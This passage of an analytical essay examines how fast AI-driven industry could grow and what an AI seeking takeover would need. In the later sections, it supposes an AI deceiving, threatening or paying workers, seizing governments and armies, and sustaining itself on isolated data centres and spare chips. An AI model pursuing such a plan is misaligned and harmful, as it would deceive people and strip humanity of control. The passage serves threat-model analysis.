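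Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* considers the objection that growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record. It replies that growth has sped up greatly over human history, so 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase. This argument keeps the possibility open but is weak evidence for any particular doubling time.

Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Bacteria can double in under an hour and insects in about a week, while humans take decades. Shulman replied that much of this slowness comes from the difficulty of finding food and from having to teach each child from scratch. With unlimited feed, chickens bred for meat grow enormous in six weeks, and software can be copied to a new robot immediately. But a chicken grows from a single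 cell with all its machinery inside, whereas a chip factory needs equipment from thousands of suppliers. Fruit flies show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but not that an industry could do it soon.

### An AI that still needs people

Until robots can do the work, people run the power stations, repair the cooling systems and replace failed chips. On Binder's figures, the robot workforce would reach tens of millions about four years after full automation began. An AI that killed or drove away most of humanity before then would probably soon lose its own power supply. A takeover in which people disappear within days therefore needs either a large existing robot workforce or a way to build machines much faster than any of these estimates allow, such as the molecular factories in Yudkowsky's plan.

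The AI could instead keep people at work by paying, threatening or deceiving them. Workers who take instructions through a headset need not know whose plan they are carrying out. The AI might then take control of governments and armies quickly, and replace human labour over the following several years. During those years people could still stop the AI by refusing to work, if enough of them understood what had happened and could coordinate.

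The AI might need much less than a whole automated economy. A few data centres with their own power supply, robots for repairs and a stock of spare chips could run for years without a chip factory. The number of robots needed would depend mostly on how many unusual breakdowns occurred, since those repairs are the hardest to automate. The chips would eventually wear out, and the AI would then need either the existing chip supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, or a complete replacement that it had already built.
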